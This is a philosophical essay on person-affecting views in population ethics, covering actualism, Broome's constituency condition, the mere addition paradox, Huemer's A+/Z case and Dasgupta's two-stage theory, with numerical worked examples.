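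The problem remains if the lives are unequal. If Eve's life would be at −10 and Fay's at −1,000, actualism implies that someone who creates Eve ought to have created Fay instead.

Broome finds it implausible in general that what people ought to do could depend on what they do. Hare and Brian Hedden have also argued against theories on which it depends on what people believe they will do. Krister Bykvist adds a practical objection, which Spencer discusses at length. You may have to know whether you will do an act before you can tell whether it is permissible, and once you know that, you have nothing left to deliberate about. Cohen describes how someone thinking about the miserable child could keep going back and forth. Deciding against having the child makes it likely that the child will never exist, so having it begins to seem permissible, but leaning towards having it makes the child's misery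 count again.

Spencer accepts some of this dependence and rejects the rest. Suppose a couple can adopt either of two children, and the second would benefit slightly more. If parents may favour their own child, adopting the first is permissible if the couple adopt that child, because the child is then theirs, but not if they adopt the second. Spencer calls this an *attractive* permission and sees no harm in it, since nobody who relies on it does wrong. An *elusive* permission disappears when someone uses it, like the permission to have the miserable child, which a person has only if they don't have the child. Spencer thinks elusive permissions are impossible, because whatever makes an act permissible must still be true when someone performs it.

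Spencer replies to Bykvist that deliberation can still rule out every act that would be wrong if chosen. If several acts remain, the agent just has to pick one, as they would between two identical options. This seems reasonable when the question is whether to have a happy child.

Attractive permissions are more worrying when creating people benefits the creator. In the valley, let each sack of grain be one unit of welfare. If Ada has no children, only the four farmers count. Having two children would have cut their total from 120 to 80, so it would have been wrong. If she does have the children, all six people count. They get 20 sacks each, and their total of 120 is the same as the farmers' total without the children, so having them was permissible. Ada's act is permissible only because she performed it, and it doubles her household's grain. This is a gain by adding claimants, and ruling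 out elusive permissions does not prevent it.

### Strong, weak and stable actualism

Hare calls the view described so far *strong actualism*. It judges every option by how its outcome compares with the others for the people who in fact exist. *Weak actualism* judges each option by how its outcome compares for the people who would exist if someone chose that option. A weak actualist therefore always counts the miserable child when assessing the choice to have it, so having the child is wrong even if the parent stays childless. Campbell and Kaczmarek find the names misleading, because weak actualism often counts people who never exist.

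Weak actualism is too severe about Eve and Fay. Creating either one is worse for her than not creating her, so the view always makes both acts wrong, even when one life would be a hundred times worse than the other. Gustafsson notes that the view also conflicts with compelling principles of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In *Modal Ethics*, Roberts (2017) argues that a single case with three possible outcomes refutes both forms of actualism.

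Spencer tries to repair strong actualism with *stable actualism*, which uses a stricter test. An option passes if it is best for the people who actually exist and would also be best for the people who would exist if someone chose it. If any options pass, only those are permissible. Stable actualism forbids having the miserable child, whether or not the parent has the child, because that option always fails the second half of the test.

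Spencer considers two further rules for cases where no option passes. *Hardline* actualism treats every option as wrong. *Hierarchical* actualism permits the options with the least regret. An option's regret is the gap between the total it gives the people who would exist under it and the highest total any option would give those same people. Creating Eve at −10 has a regret of 10 and creating Fay at −1,000 has a regret of 1,000, so hierarchical actualism requires creating Eve.

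| Choice | Strong | Weak | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy person or nobody | creating is required if done, optional if not | always optional | as strong |
| Miserable person or nobody | creating is wrong if done, permissible if not | creating is always wrong | creating is always wrong |
| Eve at −10 or Fay at −1,000 | whichever one does is wrong | both are always wrong | one must create Eve |

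The hierarchical version gives the most sensible verdicts on the two cases with miserable people. It has more trouble when there are three options.

### Wilma's extra option

In a case from Campbell and Kaczmarek, Wilma has a genetic disease that would make any child of hers miserable, but having a child would meet her emotional needs. A treatment would give the child, Pebbles, a happy life, but would leave Wilma much worse off.

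| Option | Wilma | Pebbles | Best total for those who exist under this option | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No child | 10 | Ω | 12 (from option 2) | 2 |
| 2. Child without treatment | 12 | −1 | 12 (from option 3) | 1 |
| 3. Treatment, then child | 2 | 10 | 12 (from option 3) | 0 |

All these forms of actualism imply that staying childless is wrong. If Wilma stays childless, only she counts, and she would have been better off with a miserable child. Having the miserable child is also wrong, because Pebbles would then count. The asymmetry was supposed to leave Wilma free to have no child, but she can therefore avoid wrongdoing only by having the treatment and the child, which lowers her welfare from 10 to 2.

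Suppose the law had made the treatment compulsory for anyone with the disease who conceives. Wilma would have had only options 1 and 3, and could have stayed childless without doing anything wrong. If she did stay childless, having the treatment and the child would have been forbidden, since 2 is less than 10. Repealing the law gives her option 2, which she ought not to take, but under hierarchical actualism its availability makes option 3 required. Relatives who wanted a grandchild could therefore gain by adding an option, since campaigning for the repeal could give Wilma a duty to have the child.

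One might reply that people may give their own welfare extra weight, so Wilma may stay childless for her own sake. But Campbell and Kaczmarek point out that the verdict seems just as wrong if a stranger makes the choice and only Wilma bears the cost.

They also try two new rules for cases where no option passes Spencer's test. The first permits every option in such cases. The second permits an option if whatever beats it is itself beaten. The second rule lets Wilma stay childless (option 1), because option 2 beats option 1 but is beaten by option 3. But both rules also allow a parent to have a child with welfare of −50 to raise their own welfare from 5 to 6. Each option beats the other here, because staying childless is worse for the parent considered alone, while having the child is worse for the parent and child considered together.

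Cohen keeps strong actualism as the account of what is really permissible but adds a separate rule for making decisions. Because people do not know in advance which world will be actual, they should choose the act that would come closest to being permissible if they performed it. Cohen notes that this rule selects the same acts as minimising total harm. It allows Wilma to stay childless, since this does her 2 units of harm, while the treatment would do her 10 and the miserable child would suffer 11. But minimising total harm gave the wrong answer in Ross's case, where adding an atrocious third option made leaving Anne at 1 obligatory. Campbell and Kaczmarek also observe that someone who follows Cohen's advice may know that their act is objectively wrong and that another act is objectively permissible.

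### Two choices in a row

Gustafsson has a newer objection, which concerns choices made one after another. Case One looks like this:

```
Node a
 |-- Up ................. Alice 3, Bob Ω
 |-- Down --> Node b
              |-- Up .... Alice 2, Bob 5
              |-- Down .. Alice 4, Bob 1
```

The agent would go up at either node and knows this in advance. At node a, the agent cannot control what they would do at node b. The numbers follow the same pattern as in St Jules's parenting case, with Alice in the parent's place.

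At node b, Bob will exist whatever the agent does, so Alice and Bob both count. Going up gives them a total of 7 and going down gives 5, so the agent ought to go up. At node a, the agent will in fact go up, so Bob never exists and only Alice counts. Going up gives her 3, while going down would, by backward induction, lead to 2 for her, so the agent ought to go up here as well.

Alice ends up with 3, but she would have had 4 if the agent had gone down at both nodes. Only Alice counts under the theory, yet the sequence of choices it requires leaves her worse off than the opposite choices would have.

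The argument doesn't depend on adding up welfare. At node b, 5 for Alice and 2 for Bob would be better for each of them than 4 for Alice and 1 for Bob. If it makes no moral difference which of them gets which amount, then 2 for Alice and 5 for Bob is also better than 4 and 1.

A defender could reply that Alice can have 4 only if Bob exists and gets 1 when he could have had 5. St Jules made a similar point about the parent who stays childless to avoid an obligation. Gustafsson answers that Bob never actually exists, so actualists cannot appeal to his interests. The defender's reply is more persuasive than Gustafsson's answer suggests, because going down twice would make Bob actual and give him a complaint.

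 Case Two removes Bob from the better outcome:

```
Node a
 |-- Up ................. Alice 2, Bob Ω
 |-- Down --> Node b
              |-- Up .... Alice 1, Bob 7
              |-- Down .. Alice 3, Bob Ω
```

Again the agent would go up at either node. At node b, both people would therefore be actual, and going up is better by total welfare (8 against 3) and by average welfare (4 against 3). At node a, only Alice counts, and going up gives her 2, while going down and then up would give her 1. So the agent ought to go up at node a, even though going down twice would have given Alice 3 and nobody else would have existed to complain.

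An actualist can point out that this result depends on the agent's dispositions. If the agent were going to go down at node b, Bob would never exist, only Alice would count, and the theory would require going down both times. But at node a the agent has no control over the later choice, and the theory still requires the worse course. Spencer's test does not help, since it gives the same verdicts as strong actualism at every node in both cases.

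Another response is to fix at the start who counts, so that only Alice counts at node b. Gustafsson changes Alice's 4 in Case One to 2 and shows that the theory would then permit going down at node b, which would leave Bob with 1 when he could have had 5, without helping Alice. Cohen objects to tying "actual" to one privileged world, because Sherlock Holmes would then have to ignore Watson, who is not actual, and do what he could for Tom Cruise.

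### Following the best plan

Instead of using backward induction, an agent could choose naively, taking the next step in the best available plan without asking whether they will complete it. In Case One, the best plan for Alice is to go down twice, so the agent ought to go down at node a. But at node b Bob counts as well, and the agent ought to go up. Alice then gets 2 instead of the 3 she would have had if the agent had gone up at the start.

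In Case Two, the same method leads to 1 for Alice and 7 for Bob. Alice does badly, but at least there is another person who does well. Gustafsson therefore adds Case Three, in which the agent would again go up at every node:

```
Node a
 |-- Up ........................ Alice 1, Bob Ω
 |-- Down --> Node b
              |-- Down ......... Alice 2, Bob −8
              |-- Up --> Node c
                         |-- Up .... Alice −2, Bob −2
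                         |-- Down .. Alice −1, Bob Ω
```

At node a, only Alice counts, and the best plan for her is to go down twice and get 2, so the agent ought to go down. At nodes b and c, the agent is heading for the outcome in which both people have −2, so both count. The possible totals are now −6, −4 and −1, and the best plan is to go up at b and down at c. Following all three instructions leaves Alice alone at −1, when she could have been alone at 1.

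Every course available to the agent in this case breaks at least one of the instructions, so the objection that going up at node a breaks them would apply to any other course too. If the agent went down at a, up at b and down at c, for example, Bob would never exist. Only Alice would count, so the agent ought to have gone down at b, where she would have had 2.

### What an actualist can still say

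The boldest reply is to accept that duties depend on choices. Spencer supports this by considering how people look back on their choices. Parents of a happy child are glad they had the child, while people who chose not to have one need not regret that choice. Spencer would say that someone who creates Amy at 1 instead of Bobby at 100 should likewise be glad that Amy exists, and it would be odd to be glad of an act they knew to be wrong. Other philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman, deny that such gladness shows that the act was permissible. A parent can love a child and still think it was reckless to conceive when they did.

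Hindsight also counts against actualism in Case Two. Afterwards, only Alice exists, and she has 2 when she could have had 3. Anyone who cares about her should wish that the agent had gone down twice, even though actualism required going up.

Someone might instead reject the assumption that Alice and Bob are interchangeable. In *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, Chappell proposed a modest partiality towards people who exist whatever the agent chooses, and returned to the idea in *Stable Actualism and Asymmetries of Regret* (2021). If Bob's welfare counts for less than half as much as Alice's at node b in Case One, the agent ought to go down there, and Alice gets 4. But if Bob could have had 50 instead of 5, the agent ought to go down only if his welfare counted for less than about 4 per cent as much as hers. Chappell also thinks there is a reason to create good lives, so this kind of partiality is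 an alternative to actualism rather than a defence of it.

A more cautious actualist could treat the view as a claim about value, not duty. Parsons's principle ranks states of affairs, and a ranking alone does not determine what anyone should do. Cohen similarly allows that actualism might describe only the reasons that come from welfare, leaving room for other moral reasons. A separate prohibition could then forbid parents to create miserable children. However, if a parent obeys it and is otherwise unaffected, Parsons's principle still implies that a world containing the miserable child would have been no worse. Nor would the prohibition help with Case Two, where nobody is miserable and the only question is how much welfare Alice gets.

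## How harmless additions can add up to a loss

Presentists, necessitarians and actualists each pick one group of people and judge every option by how that group fares. Someone could instead choose a new group for each pair of outcomes, counting only the people who exist in both. Broome calls a precise version of this idea the *constituency condition*. Suppose outcome y contains everyone in outcome x, plus some extra people whose lives are all worth living. Then x is at least as good as y if and only if x is at least as good as y for the people in x, who form the constituency for that comparison. Broome's only requirement for comparing how good outcomes are for a group is that one outcome is better if some members gain and none lose, and the two are equally good if nobody's welfare changes.

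The condition looks like a precise version of Narveson's slogan, but it breaks down as soon as there are three outcomes to compare. Broome's Example 1 is the case of the couple who can have no child or a child at one of two levels, now with the parents' welfare included:

| Outcome | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 1 | Ω |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The parents are the only people in both a and b, and each of them has 1 either way, so a and b are equally good. For the same reason, b and c are equally good. Equal goodness is *transitive*, so a and c must also be equally good. But a and c contain the same three people, and a is better for the child and worse for nobody, so a is better than c.

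Broome concludes that the condition is false, although common sense can handle the case because it rules out c only when a is available. Parfit's *Acts and Outcomes* gives a parallel that doesn't involve creating people. If you could save a stranger's arm only by making a great sacrifice, saving it would be admirable, but doing nothing would be permissible. If the same sacrifice could save both arms, saving only one would be wrong, while doing nothing would still be permissible. So one choice can become worse than another because a third is available. A defender of neutrality can keep the common-sense verdicts as claims about what to choose, but still needs another account of how good the outcomes are.

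### The money pump

The trades that left Shah's imaginary agent 98 cents poorer follow the same pattern as Example 1. They go from Alice not existing (b) to her being moderately happy (c), then to her being very happy (a), and back to her not existing.

In the discussion beneath Shah's post, Thornley explained which trade people would refuse under each family of theories. Presentists and necessitarians won't pay the dollar to make Alice happier, because she does not exist yet and need not exist. Actualists can refuse the last trade, because Alice will then exist and her welfare will count. People who minimise harm refuse the first trade, because it would give Alice less than she could have had. So the pump works only against someone who applies the slogan to one trade at a time. Shah accepts that a rule for choosing whole plans could avoid it too, though such rules have other problems.

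Giving new people a little weight does not prevent the loss. Suppose someone counts the value of creating a person at a tenth of its usual rate, and a very happy life for Alice is worth 2 units. They will create a moderately happy Alice for nothing, spend 1 unit to make her very happy, and then give her up for half a unit, because they value creating her at only 0.2 units. They end up half a unit worse off than when they started.

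The timing of the trades also matters. St Jules pointed out that if the offer to improve Alice's life comes after her birth, presentists and necessitarians who took the first cent will pay the dollar. They cannot go back to a world in which she never existed, so they end up with a very happy Alice and 99 cents less. By their original standard, which counted only the people who existed at the start, they would have done better to refuse the first cent. The loss here is small, but people can lose nearly everything they have through the same process.

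### Mere and benign addition

In Broome's Example 2, the parents already have one child and are thinking about having another:

| Outcome | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | First child | Second child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 15 |
| b | 4 | 4 | 5 | Ω | 13 |
| c | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The constituency condition ranks a above b, because the first child gains and the parents are unaffected. It ranks b above c, because the first child has 5 instead of 4. By transitivity, a should be better than c. But the same four people exist in a and c, and c has a higher total, shared equally, so c seems better than a. Broome suspects that common sense gives no clear guidance here, and that parents with all three options might not know what to do.

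The example is a small version of Parfit's *mere addition paradox*. World A has a large population with a high quality of life. A+ adds some people who are worse off but whose lives are still well worth living. B has twice as many people as A, all worse off than anyone in A. According to Parfit, most of us would believe that B is worse than A, that A+ is not worse than A, and that B is better than A+. These beliefs cannot all be true, because if B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A, then B cannot be worse than A.

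A *mere addition* creates people with good lives and leaves everyone else's welfare unchanged. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, uses a *benign addition* instead, in which everyone who already exists gains as well. (Broome's step from b to a falls in between, since only one of the three existing people gains.)

With mere additions, the argument proves only that B is not worse than A, and a long series of such steps may not prove even that about its last member. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, explains why with an example about careers. Being a fairly successful writer might be no worse for you than being a doctor, which might be no worse than being a slightly more successful writer. Yet the first is clearly worse than the third. "Not worse than" is not transitive when things are too different to compare precisely. This reply is not available if each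 step is better than the last, so that version of the argument is harder to escape.

### A, A+ and Z

Huemer compares three worlds:

| World | Original 1 million | Another 99 million | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Ω | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | 101 | 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 300 million | 3 |

Huemer argues that A+ is better than A whether or not the newcomers count, because the original people gain a unit each and the newcomers have lives worth living. Z is better than A+ because it has the same people, a higher total, a higher average and no inequality. So Z is better than A, even though each of the original people has fallen from 100 to 3.

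Now suppose people reach these worlds through two decisions. They first decide whether to create the newcomers. They then decide whether to share resources equally, early enough to affect how everyone's whole life goes.

```
Now: create 99 million people?
 |-- No .................. original 100, new Ω   (A)
 |-- Yes --> Later: share equally?
              |-- No ..... original 101, new 1   (A+)
              |-- Yes .... original 3,   new 3   (Z)
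```

If the original people update the set of people who count and choose one step at a time, they create the newcomers because doing so raises their own welfare from 100 to 101 each. All 100 million people then count. Sharing would take 98 units from each original person, or 98 million in total, and give each newcomer 2 units, or 198 million in total. So they share, and the original people fall to 3 each. They end up worse off than if they had never created the newcomers, even though no trader exploited them.

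The fall could continue below 3. The 100 million might next be able to raise themselves to 3.1 by creating another 900 million people at 0.1. They might then find that equal sharing would put everyone at 0.5. The total would rise from 300 million to 400 million and then to 500 million, but each group in turn would lose most of what it had.

A rigid list of the original million stops this at A+. The original people keep their 101, and the newcomers stay at 1 forever, no matter how little the original people would have to give up to help them.

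People who use an updating set but look ahead can see that creating the newcomers would lead to Z. They are in effect choosing between a welfare of 100 and 3, so they stay at A. They each forgo one unit of welfare, and 99 million people never get lives worth living, although moving to A+ would have harmed nobody. The forgone gain can be much larger. A commenter on *Repugnance and replacement*, an essay about Huemer's case, changes the original people's welfare to 4 in A and 200 in A+. The total in A+ is then 299 million, just short of Z's 300 million, so an updating set would still lead to Z. With foresight, the original people stay at 4 to avoid ending up at 3, and forgo the 200 they could have had in A+.

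We might want a rule that accepts additions that are good for everyone already there, counts newcomers equally once they exist, and keeps the original people from ending up far worse off than they began. No rule can do all three in Huemer's case, and this is the central trade-off in deciding who counts. Accepting the addition and then counting everyone equally leads to Z. Accepting it and protecting the original people leaves the newcomers at 1. A rule that protects the original people and treats any newcomers equally has to reject the addition.

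One compromise is to give newcomers' welfare less weight than the original people's. With a weight below about 49 per cent, the 198 million units that the newcomers gain from sharing would no longer outweigh the 98 million that the original people lose. But with ten times as many newcomers and the same welfare levels, the weight would have to be below about 5 per cent. Any fixed weight above zero fails to protect the original people if there are enough newcomers.

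The original people can also lose when the newcomers would have wonderful lives. In another case from *Repugnance and replacement*, 8 billion living humans and a trillion future ones would each have a welfare level of 1,000 in world A. In A+ they would each have 2,000, and 10 trillion artificial minds would serve them at level 1. In world B, the living humans die early with 10 each, the future humans never exist, and 11 trillion artificial minds have 10,000 each. If the set of those who count updates once the first 10 trillion minds exist, B ranks far above A+. Even someone who ranks worlds by average welfare, and so prefers A to Huemer's Z, would choose B, so objecting to lives barely worth living is not enough to protect the original people.

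### Ways out

One response is to deny that "better than" is transitive, so that A+ can be better than A, Z better than A+, and A better than Z. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, describes a view with this kind of structure. On Temkin's Narrow Person-Affecting View, we should want people who will exist whatever we choose to be as well off as possible. We should ignore people whose existence depends on our choice, except that we should avoid harming them by giving them less than they could have had. In one of Temkin's examples, 10 billion people at level 1,000 can arrange for others to settle a new planet:

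| Option | Original 10 billion | Settlers C | Settlers D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 800 | Ω |
| 2 | 800 | 1,100 | Ω |
| 3 | 800 | Ω | 1,100 |

Options 1 and 2 are equally good, because the same people exist in both and the two groups swap levels. If we compare only 2 and 3, they also seem equally good, because the original people have 800 either way and neither group of settlers could have had more. Yet 1 is better than 3, because the original people do better in 1 and the D settlers' happiness in 3 cannot make up for the original people's loss. On this view, the value of an outcome depends partly on what we compare it with.

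Giving up transitivity would disrupt a lot of ordinary reasoning. Temkin imagines someone choosing among seven cars by comparing two at a time and discarding the loser. This method is reliable only if no discarded car can be better than the eventual winner. For someone choosing among A, A+ and Z, each world would be worse than one of the others. Huemer supposes that four unrelated things form a circle, with p better than q, q better than r, r better than s, and s better than p. Then p and r together are better than q and s together, since p beats q and r beats s. But q and s together are also better than p and r together, since q beats r and s beats p.

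Nebel (2018) argues that the reasoning people use against transitivity would also allow a good outcome to be worse than one that is not good. Temkin used to claim that transitivity fails, but now claims only that we must give up one of several attractive premises, including transitivity. In *Rethinking the person-affecting principle*, Ross (2015) argues that Temkin's versions of the person-affecting view face serious problems, and that we could accept a similar view without giving up transitivity.

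Someone who keeps transitivity can deny that A+ is better than A. The average falls from 100 to 2, but only because A+ adds people who are glad to be alive, and everyone else gains. Parfit asks us to imagine a similar case in which the larger world is the actual one. It would then be hard to deny that the smaller world would have been worse, since many people with good lives would never have existed and everyone who did exist would have been worse off.

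A subtler way to deny it is to say that the two worlds are *incommensurate*, so that neither is better and they are not equally good either. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, defends this reading of neutrality. It resolves Example 1, because b can be incommensurate with both a and c even though a is better than c. Broome objects that this makes neutrality "greedy". Compare these worlds, which Rabinowicz uses to explain the objection:

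| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4 | Ω |
| Second | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Third | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The third world differs from the first in one bad way, Eve's loss, and one neutral way, Cain's existence, so it should be worse. But it is better than the second world, which is not worse than the first, so it cannot be worse than the first. Cain's supposedly neutral existence has cancelled out Eve's loss. In Huemer's case, the newcomers' existence could likewise cancel out both the unit that the original people gain in A+ and the 97 units they lose in Z. We could then no longer say that Z is worse than A, which is the claim that opponents of the argument most want to make.

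Others object to A+ only when Z is also possible. *Repugnance and replacement* tentatively takes this position, arguing that the original people would be selfish to keep 101 while the newcomers have 1 if everyone could have 3. The original people should therefore stay at A, which is worse than A+ only for them. Some theories based on people's complaints give the same answer, as does a two-stage procedure devised by the economist Partha Dasgupta.

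Parfit accepts that choices can depend on one another in this way, but doubts that this removes the paradox. If the larger, poorer world would be better, it is hard to see why bringing it about would be wrong, given that it would break no other moral rule. The example of the stranger's arms suggests a partial answer, since the original people may decline to give up nearly everything they have. But this only makes Z optional, and Z may still be the better world.

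Finally, we could accept Z. Huemer does, along with the *repugnant conclusion* that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a million wonderful ones. Someone who cares only about the total would accept the original people's fall because both steps raise the total. But some person-affecting views also lead to Z. Weak actualism, for example, rules out A because A+ is better for the people in A, and rules out A+ because Z is better for the people in A+. Only Z is best for its own population. When we compare totals, the same reasoning would favour the last world even if the original people had −100 there and the newcomers had 5, since the total would be 395 million. That result seems hard to reconcile with a theory meant to make existing people happy.

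### Binding oneself in advance

If A+ is objectionable only because Z is possible, the original people could try to make Z impossible by adopting an unbreakable rule against sharing before they create anyone. They would then have 101 each instead of 100, and 99 million more people would have lives worth living.

The best argument for such a rule is that the newcomers might not exist without it. Huemer notes that they would prefer A+ to A out of self-interest, since they would rather live at level 1 than not live. The commenter who changed the numbers in Huemer's case tells a fable in which fleas complain that they are tiny while dogs are enormous. A dog replies that without dogs there would be no fleas, and that being small is no less fair than not existing.

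Dasgupta once asked whether commitments of this kind would be "ethically defensible even if they were feasible". Broome thinks the most plausible answer is no. Suppose the parents in Example 2 decide between a and c before conceiving their second child. That child will exist either way, so the choice should depend on what is better for all four people, which is c. Broome also points out that the parents belong to both the original family and the larger one. It would be strange for them to do all they could to bring about a until conception, and then all they could to bring about c.

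Whether the commitment is defensible depends on what would happen without it. If the original people would create the newcomers anyway, the commitment leaves each newcomer 2 units worse off and gives them nothing in return, so Broome's objection seems decisive. If the original people would otherwise stay at A, the newcomers exist only because of the commitment, and it makes nobody worse off. But that cannot be a sufficient defence, because it would also allow the couple in Example 1 to bind themselves to giving their child 1, even if they could give the child 2 at no loss to themselves. It would even allow parents to sell a child into lifelong service before conceiving it, as long as the child's life would be just worth living.

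A commitment is easier to defend if it only protects people from a serious loss. The couple in Example 1 would lose nothing by giving their child 2, while Huemer's original people would lose 97 of their 100 units by sharing equally. The original people could promise to share whatever they have above 100, the level they would have had without the newcomers. If every unit they gave up helped the newcomers by the same amount, giving up their extra unit would raise each newcomer from 1 to about 1.02. The newcomers' welfare would then count equally, except that nobody could push the original people below 100. Unlike a rigid list, this protection would end when the last of the original people died.

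The newcomers would still have about a third of the welfare they could have had under equal sharing. They could fairly ask why it should matter so much that a million people arrived before them. The original people could reply that they would not have created anyone if they had expected to share equally, so equal sharing was never a real prospect.

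## Giving new people standing only if they are created

Huemer's newcomers have no claim to be created, but once they exist it seems unfair to leave them at 1 when everyone could have 3. Several theories are designed to respect both judgements from the start. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, explains that this is hard because neutrality about creating happy people tends to extend to too many cases. A theory may be neutral even when the new people would benefit those who already exist, or neutral between creating good lives and creating bad ones.

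### Dasgupta's two stages

Partha Dasgupta starts from the idea that members of a community have special claims on one another. As Broome sets out the theory, each population ranks outcomes by a weighted sum. Its own members' welfare counts in full, and everyone else's counts at a fraction *t* between 0 and 1:

```
value of an outcome for population J =
      total welfare of the members of J who exist in it
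  + t × total welfare of everyone else who exists in it
```

A population chooses in two stages. It first groups the options by who exists in them and keeps the best option from each group, judged from the point of view of the people who exist in those options. Since the options in a group contain nobody else, the best is the one with the highest total. The existing population then compares the remaining options by its own weighted sum.

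Broome tries this on the parents who have one child and are thinking about another:

| Option | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | First child | Second child | Total | Value for the existing three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 15 | 14 + *t* |
| b | 4 | 4 | 5 | Ω | 13 | 13 |
| c | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 + 4*t* |

Options a and c contain the same four people, so c eliminates a. The family then compares 13 with 12 + 4*t*. They should have no second child if *t* is below one quarter, and should have the child and share equally if it is above. The threshold is a quarter because the first child would give up 1 unit and the second would have 4.

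A happier second child would lower the threshold. With 40 in option c instead of 4, any *t* above one fortieth would require the family to have the child at the first child's expense. Only a weight of zero keeps the family fully neutral about creating happy people. But a weight of zero also permits a parent to have a child at −50 to rise from 5 to 6, which any *t* above one fiftieth would forbid. Most people want both neutrality in the first case and a prohibition in the second, and no single weight gives both.

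The procedure also makes the choice between a and b depend on whether c is available. If equal sharing were impossible, a would survive the first stage and beat b, since 14 + *t* is more than 13. This breaks a standard condition of rational choice, that someone who picks an option should still pick it when some of the other options are removed. Broome sees no harm in this, because ordinary intuitions about having children break such conditions too. But a relative who wants the first child to have 6 instead of 5 could exploit it by making equal sharing impossible, perhaps by tying up the family's money in a trust.

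### Exchanging one newcomer for another

In another of Broome's examples, the badly off child in option a is a different child from the one in option c:

| Option | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | First child | Second child | Different second child | Value for the existing three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a′ | 4 | 4 | 6 | Ω | 1 | 14 + *t* |
| b | 4 | 4 | 5 | Ω | Ω | 13 |
| c | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Ω | 12 + 4*t* |

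Each option now has its own population, so all three survive the first stage, and a′ wins for any *t* below two thirds. The pattern of welfare is the same as before except for which child would be at level 1. Suppose the parents could share equally with a child conceived in March but not with one conceived in April. They could wait until April and have a child at level 1 without breaking any rule.

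Sorting the options by the *number* of people in them would fix this, because a′ and c both contain four people, so c would eliminate a′. Broome replies that this gives up the reason for the theory. The members of a family may well have special claims on each other because they form a community, but sorting by number doesn't pick out a community.

Broome also doubts that community can justify the discount. An outsider who wants to join a community has an interest in joining, which the members' own interests may outweigh. But on Narveson's argument, a child who may never exist has no interest in being born. Dasgupta came to agree that the reason for creating people is that good lives are part of the good, not that creating them serves their interests. Broome points out that this reason does not come from those people's claims, so saying that outsiders have weaker claims on the community no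 longer helps to justify the discount.

Before conception, the three existing people rank a above c as long as *t* is below two thirds, so if they acted on that ranking, their aims would change at conception. Dasgupta avoids this by having c eliminate a in advance, but then Broome cannot see what the family's ranking means. It gives some weight to outsiders, so it does not describe the family's interests, and they cannot use it to decide what to do, because they ought to choose c over a.

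One could read the first stage as a forecast, like backward induction. The enlarged family would choose c, so a is not really available. But a forecast should depend on what the enlarged family *would* do, not on what it ought to do. If the parents know they would go on favouring their first child, the forecast is a, which beats b. On this reading, parents should have the second child if they expect to treat it unfairly, but not if they expect to be fair.

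### Adding one more person

St Jules's *Repugnance and replacement* favours a theory like Dasgupta's and describes several versions. In the *narrow* version, an outcome can eliminate another at the first stage only if exactly the same people exist in both. The *wide-ish* version requires only that the same number of people exist in both. The second stage of both versions selects whatever is best for the people who will exist under every option. A *fully wide* version also gives some weight to everyone else, by multiplying their average welfare in each outcome by the smallest number of such people in any outcome.

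If someone must create either Amy at 1 or Bobby at 100, the narrow version permits either choice, while the wide-ish version rules out creating Amy. The fully wide version matters most in the earlier case where artificial minds replace humanity. There, the other two versions protect the 8 billion living humans. The fully wide version does not, because at least a trillion new beings will exist whatever happens, and they could have 10,000 each instead of 1,000. Their gain of 9,000 trillion units far exceeds the living humans' loss of about 8 trillion.

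St Jules notices that adding a single person can evade the same-number test. In Huemer's case, Z eliminates A+, and the original people then choose to stay at A. If Z contained one more person than A+, it would eliminate nothing, and the original people would choose A+, leaving the newcomers at 1. Similarly, in the family case, if the only way to share equally is to have twins, with all five people at 4, option a is not eliminated and wins.

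St Jules's repair uses a fixed set of ways of ranking outcomes and eliminates an option whenever all of them rank some other available option higher. Suppose the set contains total and average welfare. The family with twins has a total of 20 and an average of 4, compared with 15 and 3.75 in option a, so option a is eliminated. Option b remains because its average of about 4.3 is higher than the average with twins. It then wins because the existing three people have a total of 13 in option b and only 12 with twins.

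This works as long as the rankings agree. If everyone in the family with twins had 3.7, their total would still be higher than option a's, but their average would be slightly lower, so option a would survive and win again. Using fewer rankings makes it easier to eliminate options, but if total welfare were the only ranking, only the outcome with the highest total would survive, and the existing people would lose their protection.

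The second stage also has to account for newcomers with bad lives. St Jules suggests either counting every bad life in full or letting the newcomers' good lives offset their bad ones, with any surplus good ignored. Suppose a community could create a thousand people with a welfare of 50 and one with a welfare of −1, without affecting anyone else. The first rule forbids this and the second permits it.

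### Reasons that depend on existence

Theories based on complaints don't discount anyone who exists. They explain neutrality by pointing out that people who never exist have no complaint.

Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, gives a deeper argument for this approach. Frick thinks philosophers are wrong to treat well-being as something to promote, which makes creating a happy person look like one more way of producing it. On Frick's view, our reasons to confer well-being on people are conditional on their existence. As in Narveson's comparison with promises, someone who makes none complies with the reason to keep promises as fully as someone who makes many and keeps them all. Similarly, a couple complies with the reason to confer well-being on their children if they have a happy child or no child, but not if they have a miserable one.

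The conditional alone does not require the couple to give their child 2 instead of 1 when both lives are worth living. So Frick adds a maximisation requirement for cases where the same person will exist either way, and a selection requirement for choosing between different possible people. Frick also derives claims about which outcomes are better from claims about what we have reason to do, and concludes that how two outcomes compare can depend on which others are available. This dependence resolves the mere addition paradox, but it also makes it possible to gain by adding options. How far it can be abused is easier to see in theories that give a numerical rule.

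### Minimising harm

One such rule is to minimise total harm, as in Ross's case. Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* measures a person's harm as how far their welfare falls below their *peak*, the highest welfare they have in any available outcome, with non-existence counted as 0. A child at −50 who need not have existed therefore suffers 50 units of harm, while a child who would have been happy but is never created still suffers none.

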